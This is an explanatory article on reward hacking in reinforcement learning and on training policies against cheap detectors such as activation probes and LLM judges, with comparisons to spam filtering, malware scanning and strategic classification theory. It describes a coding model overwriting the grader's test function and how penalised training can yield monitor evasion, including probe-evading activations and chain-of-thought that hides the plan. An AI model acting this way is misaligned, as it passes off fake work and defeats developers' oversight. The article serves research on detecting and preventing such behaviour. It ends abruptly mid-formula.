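# Training reinforcement learning policies against lightweight reward hacking detectors

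## Reinforcement learning, reward hacking and cheap detectors

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in training through a flaw in how its developers measure success, without doing the intended task. A coding model may tamper with the tests that grade it. A medical chatbot may endorse a patient's wrong guess because its grader gives some credit for agreement. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compares this to people using loopholes, such as lying about a birthday at a restaurant to get free cake.

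Developers who notice reward hacking can add a lightweight detector, which many authors call a "monitor", to the training run. The detector scores each answer for signs of cheating, and the developers reduce the reward for any answer it flags. But this score is the same kind of signal that the model has already learned to exploit. The penalty may teach the model either to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the detector misses.

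### Policies, rollouts and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. The system's rule for choosing what to do is called its policy. A language model is itself a policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. One complete response or attempt is called a rollout.

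In the textbook example of reinforcement learning, a controller learns to balance a pole on a moving cart and receives a reward for every moment the pole stays up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how language model training differs. It starts from a capable pretrained model rather than random settings, and the reward usually comes once, for the whole response, so the reward for a long program doesn't indicate which lines earned it.

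Several of the experiments on detectors use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, often 16, and GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. Rollouts that score above the average become more probable, and those below it become less probable. A bad answer can therefore become more probable if the others in its group score worse.

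Chasing reward can pull a model a long way from the fluent system it was at the start, so developers often add KL regularisation, a term that charges the policy for its distance from a reference model. The reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. In Lambert's notation, slightly simplified, training then looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

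KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each response the policy writes, we divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the reference gives it, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows large when the policy often writes responses that the reference would almost never write. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

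### A coding task whose tests the model can replace

For *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda built a training environment with a simple loophole. They give Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, LeetCode programming problems, such as finding the median of two sorted lists. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer, but doesn't specify whether the model may change that function. In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one of the same name, so if the response defines its own run_tests(), the grader calls that version, which will pass any answer if it checks nothing. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same researchers, argues that people who build coding environments could easily create this loophole by mistake, for instance by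 loading the tests before running the model's code.

The reward is 3.0 for passing the tests plus 0.5 for code that compiles. To find out what really happened, the experimenters also run the original tests where the model's code cannot replace them. They then sort the rollouts into five categories. For code that compiles, the rewards come out like this:

| What the rollout does | Category | Reward |
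|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem and leaves the test function alone | Correct | 3.5 |
| Solves the problem and also redefines the test function | Correct, with attempted reward hack | 3.5 |
| Fails the original tests but passes its own version | Reward hack | 3.5 |
| Redefines the test function but fails even its own version | Attempted reward hack | 0.5 |
| Fails the original tests and leaves the test function alone | Incorrect | 0.5 |

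An honest solution and a hack receive the same reward, but the hack is easier to produce. The untrained model solves only about a fifth of these problems, while a test function that checks nothing works on all of them. *Steering RL Training* reports that the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses before training, and hacked in about 79% after 200 steps with the loophole open.

KL regularisation does little to prevent this. The reference policy redefines the function 0.09% of the time, so a policy that always does so has a KL divergence from it of at least 7 (the natural logarithm of 1/0.0009). At the setting Wong and colleagues use, β = 0.001, a divergence of 7 gives a penalty of 0.007, compared with a reward of 3. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

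### Four kinds of cheap detector

Anyone who knew about this particular loophole would close it, or flag every response that defines a function with that name. Detectors matter for loopholes that nobody has found yet, so a useful one has to catch cheating it has no specific description of. It also has to be lightweight, meaning that it takes little enough compute for developers to run it throughout training. Wong and colleagues generate 256 rollouts at each of 400 training steps, or more than 100,000 in a run, and a detector that feeds into the reward must score all of them.

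The kind of detector that needs the least compute is a text rule or a simple classifier over words and code features. Its only input is the finished text. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several detectors on the output of a coding agent with eight billion parameters. On a single processor thread, a classifier based on word frequencies took less than a millisecond per rollout, and one based on 15 features of the code's structure took about 0.4 milliseconds. Such detectors miss anything their features do not describe. The structural features separated cheating from honest work almost perfectly when the agent could edit the test file, but did no better than chance when it could not and cheated by hard-coding the expected outputs.

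An activation probe is a small classifier that converts a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it writes, into a score for deception or cheating. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds no text to process. Jiang and colleagues measured about 3 milliseconds per rollout for their probe, against 36 milliseconds and 1,140 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) for a prompted language model the same size as the agent. Probes do require some extra engineering. The runs in *Steering RL Training* that stored activations needed a fifth graphics processor alongside the usual four and cost about $60 each.

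A probe measures how closely its input resembles its training examples, and its score comes with no explanation. Wong and colleagues trained their standard coding probe on datasets of deceptive and sycophantic answers unrelated to LeetCode, which roughly matches the situation of a developer who does not know what the loophole is. Probes also have a difficulty that text rules do not, because their input comes from the model that training is changing.

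An LLM judge is a second language model instructed to score the first one's output. Wong and colleagues mostly use Qwen3 235B, which is nearly sixty times the size of the policy by parameter count. Its instructions describe reward hacking in general terms without mentioning the loophole, and it returns a single whole number from 0 to 10, which keeps the cost down. Such a judge is lightweight only compared with a human reviewer or a reasoning model that deliberates over every rollout. It does not run the code, so it must infer from the text whether a test would ever fail. *Steering RL Training* used Claude Haiku 4.5 as its judge, querying it once per response because of cost and time limits. That judge had trouble with long responses, comments that misdescribed the code, and test cases that could never raise an error.

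Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a judge can score this text too. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more capable model and found that it caught far more cheating than a judge that saw only the model's actions, because the model often stated its plan outright in its reasoning. However, the judge has to process this extra text, which can be much longer than the answer, and it can't see anything the model works out without writing it down. This kind of detector can't be used in the run_tests() experiments, because the researchers switched off the model's written reasoning.

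### Recall and false positives

Most detectors return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real misconduct that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent rollouts that it flags. Wong and colleagues report both for one probe at three thresholds on the coding task. Applied to an imaginary batch of 1,000 rollouts, 200 of them hacks, their rates give these counts:

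| Threshold | Hacks flagged | Hacks missed | Innocent rollouts flagged | Innocent rollouts passed | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 26 | 174 | 6 | 794 | 13% | 0.8% |
| 0.48 | 102 | 98 | 77 | 723 | 51% | 9.6% |
| 0.29 | 176 | 24 | 318 | 482 | 88% | 39.7% |

Lowering the threshold catches more hacks, but by the bottom row almost two in three alarms are false. The researchers set the thresholds to give false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's own validation data. On coding problems, the 5% rate roughly doubled and the 10% rate roughly quadrupled, so a developer who calibrates a probe on one kind of data cannot count on the same error rates on another.

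### The combined reward

The usual way to train against a detector is to subtract its verdict from the task reward:

combined reward = R − λ · D

Here R is the task reward, D is the detector's output and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. D can be 0 or 1, depending on whether the detector's score crosses a threshold, or it can be the score itself, so that more suspicious rollouts get larger penalties. Jiang and colleagues use the score, with R equal to 1 if the code passes the tests the agent can see. Wong and colleagues try both forms, with penalties of half, one and two times the 3.0 points for correctness. They also try screening, which drops flagged rollouts from the update, so that training neither rewards nor discourages the hacks in them.

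A penalty removes the incentive to hack only if it makes a hack's expected reward lower than an honest attempt's. Wong and colleagues estimate that the policy solves about 35% of its problems when hacking starts to increase rapidly. An honest attempt is then worth an average of 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 = 1.55 points, minus the penalty λ times the false positive rate. A hack is worth 3.5 points minus λ times the recall. With the probe at its middle threshold and λ = 3, a hack is worth 1.97 points and an honest attempt 1.26, so the policy still gains by hacking. Doubling the penalty reduces these values to 0.44 and 0.97, which makes the honest attempt the better choice. This assumes that recall stays at 51% during training, but recall depends on what the policy's hacks look like.

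### What the training can produce

Training against a detector can produce an honest policy, in which the model stops redefining the test function and tries to solve the problem. It can also produce evasion, in which the model keeps hacking in ways the detector misses. In semantic evasion, the policy shifts towards hacks that the detector would have misjudged from the start. In representation evasion, training changes the model's activations so that a probe's score drops. If the detector is a judge that reads the chain of thought, the model may stop mentioning its plan there but still carry out the hack, which is known as obfuscated reward hacking.

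The policy may also keep hacking openly. If the penalty is small or the detector rarely fires, hacking still gets the highest reward, and the policy has no incentive to disguise it.

The last possibility is collapse into useless answers, which Wong and colleagues saw in a handful of runs. If λ = 3 and the detector wrongly flags an honest but incorrect solution, that solution earns 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. A trivial program that compiles, attempts nothing and isn't flagged earns 0.5. In a group of mostly flagged failures, the trivial program scores highest, so training makes it more common.

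Open hacking is easy to spot, because the alarms keep coming. Collapse shows up in the share of problems solved. An honest policy and an evasive one are much harder to tell apart, since the alarms die down in both cases. If h is the share of rollouts that are hacks,

alarm rate = h × recall + (1 − h) × false positive rate

For the imaginary batch at the middle threshold, this gives an alarm rate of about 18%. If the rate drops to 2% during training, hacking may have stopped, with 2% of honest programs still triggering the detector, or every rollout may now be a hack, with recall down to 2%. The alarm rate depends on the hack rate, recall and the false positive rate, and the penalty affects all three. It can fall even when there was no hacking to remove. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the probe at first flagged around 60% of rollouts, none of them hacks. By the end of training it flagged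 almost none, and the model's activations had drifted away from the pattern the probe responds to. OpenAI warns of the same difficulty with reasoning, where it is hard in practice to measure when a model begins to hide its intent.

The experiments therefore need a measure of hacking that is not used in the reward. The run_tests() environment uses the original tests for this. Jiang and colleagues keep twelve hidden test cases per problem and have a separate LLM judge label the rollouts. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, takes a similar approach with a test bed of about 750 coding problems, which pairs exploitable graders for 26 kinds of exploit with one secure grader. It measures hacking by the difference between the two graders' rewards. This measure can mistake ordinary bugs for hacks, because a program with a bug but no exploit can pass a weak test and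 fail the secure one. Many of the apparent hacks in an early run were bugs of this kind.

Such measures are scarce outside the laboratory. A developer with an affordable secure grader for every task would use it as the reward. Without one, a developer can only read samples by hand or keep a held-out detector, which is used to check the result and never influences training. This check is weaker if the held-out detector shares blind spots with the one used in training. When Wong and colleagues trained a policy against one LLM judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges, which the policy had never trained against, fell by 30 to 34%.

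## Spam filters and malware scanners against adapting opponents, 1980s to 2010s

Long before anyone trained a language model against a detector, email providers and antivirus companies ran lightweight detectors against people who could adapt to them. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) notes that the two sides define each other, since spam works if it evades filters and a filter works if it recognizes spam.

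### Keyword rules and statistical filters

The first spam email went out in 1978, when a marketing representative at Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to about 400 people on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. By 2005, spam made up more than two thirds of all email, according to *Stopping Spam*, by Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite, published that year.

Early filters looked for words and phrases that programmers had chosen. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending six months on such rules. Flagging every message with the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent were much harder to catch, because stricter rules also flagged more legitimate mail.

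Graham then replaced the hand-picked words with counts from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. Leaving aside some special handling of rare words, the filter estimates the probability that a message containing a given word is spam as

p = (b / B) ÷ (b / B + 2g / G)

Here b and g are the number of times the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and B and G are the numbers of messages of each kind. The factor of 2 makes the filter slower to condemn a word, since most users mind losing a real message far more than reading a spam. For each new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose p lies furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

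P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ ÷ (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

The filter treats a message as spam if its combined spam probability exceeds 0.9. Two words with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 would give 0.9997 on their own, but words that rarely occur in spam, such as "though" and "apparently", lower the result.

Graham reported that this filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. A follow-up, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), reports 4 misses among about 1,750 spams in one month, and 5 false positives among about 7,740 legitimate messages overall (0.06%). Graham did not trust the false positive rate because the sample was small. The numbers also come from one programmer's mailbox, at a time when spammers had not yet seriously tried to beat statistical filters.

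Graham expected spammers to try to evade the filter, and compared most earlier anti-spam techniques to pesticides that breed resistant insects. But he thought that a retrained filter would learn to treat disguises as signs of spam, since deliberate misspellings hardly ever occur in honest mail. Spammers also have to sell something, and a message that passes for ordinary mail must leave out most of the sales pitch. Spam already drew at best 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mail-order catalog. One of the four spams that got through in the later test was a neutral note with a link. Graham bet that too few people would click on notes like this for them to be worth sending.

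### How the senders adapted

The review *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes Microsoft's work on statistical filters, which began in 1997. Microsoft's first filter learned from the hand-labeled mail of 20 users and then went many months without an update. This worked well enough while spam stayed the same, but as filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocuous ones to add.

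The review includes a measurement from Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters in one particular way. Legitimate mail rarely did this, so it was easy to detect, and spammers dropped it soon after filters began to look for it. By 2004 its share was 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that used a method of breaking up words rose from 7% to 15%. This method had many variants, some of them hard to detect. The two disguises together accounted for at most 12% of Hotmail's spam in 2003 and at least 15% a year later, so tracking only the first would have given the false impression that the filters had completely succeeded.

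Spammers also adapted quickly, in some cases within a week of Hotmail deploying a technique that had worked well on years of stored mail. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. But when Cormack's public evaluation ran old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman leave open whether spammers were making progress or just rotating between techniques. Either way, these results suggest that adaptation is a much bigger problem for a fixed filter than for one its operator keeps retraining.

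Hotmail retrained its spam filter constantly, so a new disguise still worked, but for a shorter time. Each day, more than 100,000 volunteers labeled a message they had received as spam or good mail, and better algorithms could learn a new filter from over a million messages in about an hour.

### Reputation, authentication and payments

Defenders also used signals that a sender could not change by rewriting the message, such as the internet address it came from. Providers shared blacklists of addresses known to send spam. Some spammers responded by buying enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages in the hour or so before a list updated. Others rented home computers that specialists had infected, in one case for $3 per computer per month. Blacklists also blocked some legitimate senders, such as those who inherited a blacklisted address.

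Authentication lets a receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names. When one such standard, SenderID, came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and truthfully certified that their mail came from those domains. This did limited damage because the standard was meant to stop spammers from exploiting another domain's good reputation, and a new domain has not yet earned one. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with SenderID, which helped filters learn which senders to trust.

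The most expensive thing to replace turned out to be a bank account. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, collected nearly a billion spam-advertised links over three months and made more than 100 purchases from the sites behind them. Just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, then followed 40 of the sales programs that pay spammers a commission, while card networks and brand owners were closing the sellers' accounts. Between them, the two studies give a rough idea of what each loss costs a seller:

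| What the defenders take away | What it takes to replace |
|---|---|
| A web domain | A few dollars at most, and minutes |
| A thousand infected computers | About $5 to $200 |
| A merchant bank account | Days or weeks, and possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue |

A focused campaign against counterfeit software severely reduced its credit card sales. A less careful campaign against online pharmacies closed some programs, pushed others towards riskier ways of taking payment, and reduced the share of orders that went through. These campaigns are the best evidence in the history of spam that a defense reduced the activity itself, although the approach only works on spam that needs card payments. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) had warned that a significant portion of spam does not directly sell goods, and that spammers had recovered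 from major setbacks before.

### Why no scanner can catch every virus

Malware scanners face a similar contest, and Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proves that no scanner can be perfect. He defines a virus as a program that infects other programs. Suppose a procedure D could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it is a virus. A programmer could then write a program P that runs D on P itself, infects other programs if D classifies P as harmless, and infects nothing if D classifies P as a virus. D is wrong about P in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

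The proof shows that no detector can be right about every program. It gives no error rate for practical scanners, and it doesn't rule out a scanner that accepts false alarms, since wrongly flagging P is harmless. Cohen concluded that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, but that a virus can be written to get around whichever scheme is used.

Cohen's simplest scheme is a signature scanner, which does not run any file containing a line known from a particular virus. It fails once the virus's author changes that line. Cohen also described viruses that change their own code each time they copy themselves, and proved that no procedure can always decide whether two such variants are equivalent.

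A scanner can also watch what a program does, but viruses use the same system services as legitimate software. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself even meets Cohen's definition of a virus. A scanner can raise an alarm when some rare action becomes too frequent, but a virus writer who knows the threshold can keep the virus below it. Cohen points out that a low threshold could still slow such a virus down, so a detector may limit the damage from misconduct that it never flags.

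Cohen also argued for varied defenses, since a single virus could defeat everyone if they all used the same defense. Graham later made a similar case for filters trained on each user's own mail. A spammer can keep adjusting a message against a desktop copy of a shared filter until it gets through, but if every user has a different filter, each adjustment requires a test mailing. Testing has been easier for malware authors, who, according to *Trident* (2026), often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them.

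### How fast malware classifiers decay

Machine learning has come to dominate malware research over the past two decades, and published classifiers often score close to perfect. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this success came from how the classifiers were tested. Researchers usually split a collection of apps at random into training and test sets, so the classifier can train on close relatives of the malware in the test set, including families that nobody would have seen yet in real use.

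The researchers retested two well-known classifiers using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware. They trained the classifiers on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the next two years. They report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. A later extension, *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), used 259,230 apps and tested on those from 2015 to 2018.

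| Study | Classifier | F1, random split | F1, tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

In the first study, about three quarters of the later apps flagged as malware really were malware, but average recall was only 48% for Drebin and 20% for MaMaDroid. Someone who checked only the flagged apps would therefore have thought these classifiers were working reasonably well.

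Some of the decline came from changes in Android and its benign apps, not from evasion. Kan and colleagues also found less decay for Windows and PDF malware, so the Android figures are not a general rate. But the true recall may have been even lower. Both studies label an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flag it and as benign if none does, so malware that every engine missed would count as benign.

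Retraining recovers most of the loss. Pendlebury and colleagues updated Drebin every month for two years, labeling only the apps about which it was least certain:

| Share of new apps labeled | Apps labeled | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 |

By one cited estimate, an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labeling 1% of the apps would take about nine days of work over the two years, labeling 10% would take about 90, and labeling all of them would take 900, which is longer than the two years.

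### Whether filtering reduced spam

Filtering reduced the spam that people saw. Taylor and Fingal (2007) write in *The War Against Spam* that Google's filters caught the overwhelming majority of spam and that users rarely felt the need to check the spam folder for lost mail. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman likewise found that only a small fraction of spam reached users.

There is no sign that filtering reduced the amount of spam sent. Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, as filters became standard. Sending cost so little that a spammer who lost 90% of messages to filters could make up for it by sending ten times as many. These totals don't show how much spam there would have been without filters, but they do show that spammers didn't simply give up when faced with good filters.

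Some abuse also moved from email to other media. Similar abuse appeared in instant messages, chat rooms, search results and clicks on advertisements. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman expected spammers to move to other applications if email became unprofitable. It is unclear how much of this was a response to email filters, since those media were growing anyway.

The defenses that held up best made evasion harder or spam less profitable. Constant retraining shortened the time each disguise worked, authentication made it harder to exploit another sender's good reputation, and closing bank accounts cut off spammers' income. Rules that spammers could satisfy with an easy change to the message mostly led to spam that looked different.

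### Where the comparison with training fails

Part of the comparison with reward hacking holds well. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) stresses that an attacker who disguises malware must keep it working, which rules out many changes. A reward hack has the same constraint, because it has to fool the grader as well as the detector. Formal models of contests between attackers and detectors, which date from 2004 onwards, build on the idea that attackers give something up when they disguise an attack.

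A spammer has aims and a budget, and can deliberately invent a new disguise, hire help, or leave the business when it stops making money. Training can push a policy towards evasion even if the policy has no such aim. However, training can only strengthen responses that the policy already produces at least occasionally. If no rollout contains a disguised hack, training cannot reinforce one, however much reward it would have earned.

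A spammer usually learns only whether a test message arrived. A policy trained with a detector in its reward gets far more feedback, because the detector's score for every rollout feeds into training. Even a malware author with a public scanner gets far less. A missed hack also does more harm than a missed spam message, because it earns the full reward and training then makes it more common.

The biggest difference between spam filtering and policy training is that a filter's operator cannot alter the spammer. Blocking a message leaves the sender as willing to spam as before, so the history of filtering has no real counterpart to an honest policy. A developer changes the policy itself, can keep it close to a reference model, and can restore an earlier copy if the run goes wrong. But changing the policy can also change the activations that a probe uses, a danger that email filtering didn't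 have because spammers could change their messages but not how a filter processed them.

Fast retraining worked well for email providers, but it may be the hardest defense to copy. It depended on recipients who could recognize spam at a glance and label hundreds of thousands of messages. A developer looking for an unknown loophole has no comparable group of labelers, and an expert may need to run the code to find out whether a solution is real.

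## The theory of classifying those who respond to the classifier, 2004 to 2020

Machine learning usually assumes that a classifier will be applied to the same kind of data it was trained on. That assumption fails when spammers adapt to a filter. In 2004 computer scientists began to model this kind of contest as a game in which each side chooses its best reply to the other. The early models treated every response to a classifier as cheating. By 2018 some researchers were also studying when people respond by actually acquiring the quality the classifier is meant to measure. Similarly, a policy trained against a reward hacking detector may stop hacking or may learn to hack without being detected.

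### A spammer who weighs costs

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) model a spammer who receives a payoff for each spam that gets through and a penalty for each change to the message. The spammer finds the changes with the lowest total penalty that would make the filter accept the message, and makes them only if that total is less than the payoff.

The filter in their model is naive Bayes, closely related to Graham's. It gives every word a positive or negative score and flags any message whose total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message scores 6 points above the threshold, and the most innocent words available each subtract 1.5 points. Adding four of them gets the message through. If each added word lowers the spammer's utility by 1 and a delivered spam raises it by 20, the spammer adds them.

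The filter's best reply is to work out what this spammer would send. For each message x′ that might arrive, it recalculates how likely a spammer is to have sent it:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original message x that the spammer would turn into x′

If spammers know how the filter works, a harmless-looking message becomes suspicious when it is the easiest disguise for a lot of spam. A message that looks like undisguised spam becomes less suspicious, because those spammers would not send it.

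Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. In the results below, the penalty for flagging a legitimate message is ten times the penalty for missing a spam message.

| What the simulated spammer does | Spam the ordinary filter misses | Spam the adversary-aware filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
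| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words totaling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter, while the adversary-aware filter did about as well as if nobody had tampered with the mail. It also flagged at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

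These results are close to a best case for the defender. A program played the spammer, and each side knew the other's costs exactly. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such exact knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they expect each side can make a rough guess. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, argues that most game-theoretic work on the problem shares this assumption and that it is untenable in security.

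The players also moved only once each. When the researchers let the game continue, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added innocent words, the filter learned to discount them, the spammer dropped them, and the filter went back to counting them as signs of legitimate mail. Real spammers may also rotate between techniques, and in this simulation the rotation arose solely because each side responded to the other.

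### Why a defender may gain by randomizing

A game settles down if it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work out the equilibria of a game in which the attacker's payoff from an attack v is

R(v) − c · D(v)

R(v) is the reward for the attack, c is the penalty for being detected, and D(v) is 1 if the defender flags the attack and 0 otherwise. The attacker's objective, R(v) − c · D(v), has the same form as the combined reward R − λ · D in training. In both cases, detection subtracts a penalty but does not cancel the reward, which the researchers admit is wrong for a spam filter that deletes the message.

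The defender in this game loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses from false alarms. A small example shows why the defender should randomize. Suppose a large attack is worth 3 to the attacker, a small attack is worth 1, and the attacker loses 4 if detected. Some innocent behavior resembles the large attack, so the defender loses 1 from false alarms if it always flags such behavior. The small attack looks so ordinary that the defender would lose more by flagging it than it would save.

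| How often the defender flags the large attack | Attacker's payoff from the large attack | Attacker's payoff from the small attack | Cost of false alarms | Defender's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Half the time | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the defender always flags the large attack, the attacker switches to the small one, and the defender raises false alarms without catching anything. If the defender then stops flagging, the attacker switches back. Flagging the large attack half the time makes it no better for the attacker than the small one, and raises half as many false alarms as always flagging it.

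Dritsoula and colleagues find that in most versions of the game, both sides randomize at every equilibrium. They also prove that if innocent users sometimes produce every pattern, the probability of detection at equilibrium never falls as the attack's reward rises. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) extends the game to a defender who is unsure what the attacker wants, and to attacks that lose different amounts when detected. The defender still randomizes, and chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result.

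A developer can apply this result without randomizing penalties. Training responds to average reward, so a policy that loses 4 points on a random half of its large hacks gets roughly the same incentive as one that loses 2 points on all of them. The result still implies that the expected penalty for each kind of hack should match what the policy gains from it.

### Announcing the rule first

In the equilibrium game, both sides move at once. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) notes that most researchers consider it more realistic to let one side see the other's move before choosing its own. A spammer, for instance, usually faces a filter that is already running.

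Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study a game of this kind, in which the people responding need not be criminals. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which returns 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A player called Contestant sees the classifier and may change a person's features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

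Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so it makes a change only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify as many people as possible correctly, where the correct label depends on their original features.

Their example is a school that wants to admit students who will do well. Studies have found that the number of books in a student's home predicts success at school. In a version with invented numbers, students from homes with more than 100 books succeed, and each extra book costs a family 0.04. A cut-off of 100 books would classify past students perfectly. Once the school announces it, any family with more than 50 books can reach the cut-off for less than 2, and the school admits all of their children. The rule worked on the old data because nobody had bought books to get into the school, but announcing it gives families a reason to buy them that has nothing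 to do with how well their children will learn.

Jury can anticipate this by raising the cut-off to 150. Only families with more than 100 books then find it worthwhile to buy the rest, so the school admits exactly the students it wanted. But some good students' families now have to buy books they won't read. Later researchers criticized strategic classification for such social costs.

This solution works for what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs. In the simplest case, every set of features has a price g, and a change costs the difference in price:

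c(x, y) = max(0, g(y) − g(x))

They prove that Jury then loses nothing by using only rules of the form "accept if g(x) is at least t". Jury should rank people by how hard their features are to acquire and use the data only to choose the threshold t. Jury should ignore a feature that anyone can change freely, however well it predicted success in the past. People fighting spam likewise found bank accounts more useful than words.

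Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to changing each of 15 features. Removing a link loses a spammer revenue, for example, while adding words takes almost no effort. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming, and even when the assumed costs were partly wrong. As in the earlier spam experiment, the gaming was simulated.

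With more complicated cost functions, even getting close to Jury's best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding rules that no small adjustment can improve, under a similar assumption. A developer therefore can't expect an efficient general method for finding the best detector, even with full knowledge of how the policy will respond.

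Jury could also keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues argue that this is not robust, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. Secrecy protects even less in training, because the policy gets feedback on every rollout.

### When a rule can reward real effort

In the school example, Jury judges everyone by their original features, so a family that responds to the rule by buying books and reading them with their children still counts as gaming. The model therefore cannot represent an honest policy.

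Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish effort that an evaluator wants from effort that only improves the score. In their example, a student has a fixed amount of time to spend on studying, cheating on a test, or copying homework answers. The teacher sees only the test and homework scores, and must find a grading rule that makes studying the best use of the student's time.

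In their example, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to both. Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test score and copying is the fastest way to raise the homework score, so it may seem that studying can't win. If scores rise steadily with time spent, an hour adds this much to the final grade:

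| Weight on test / homework | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% / 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds, because studying helps with both pieces of work, while each kind of cheating helps with only one.

There is a limit to what the weights can do. Suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. A student can then replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same 2 points on each score, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. No choice of weights fixes this. In general, studying can win only if

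(studying's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect) + (studying's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect) ≥ 1

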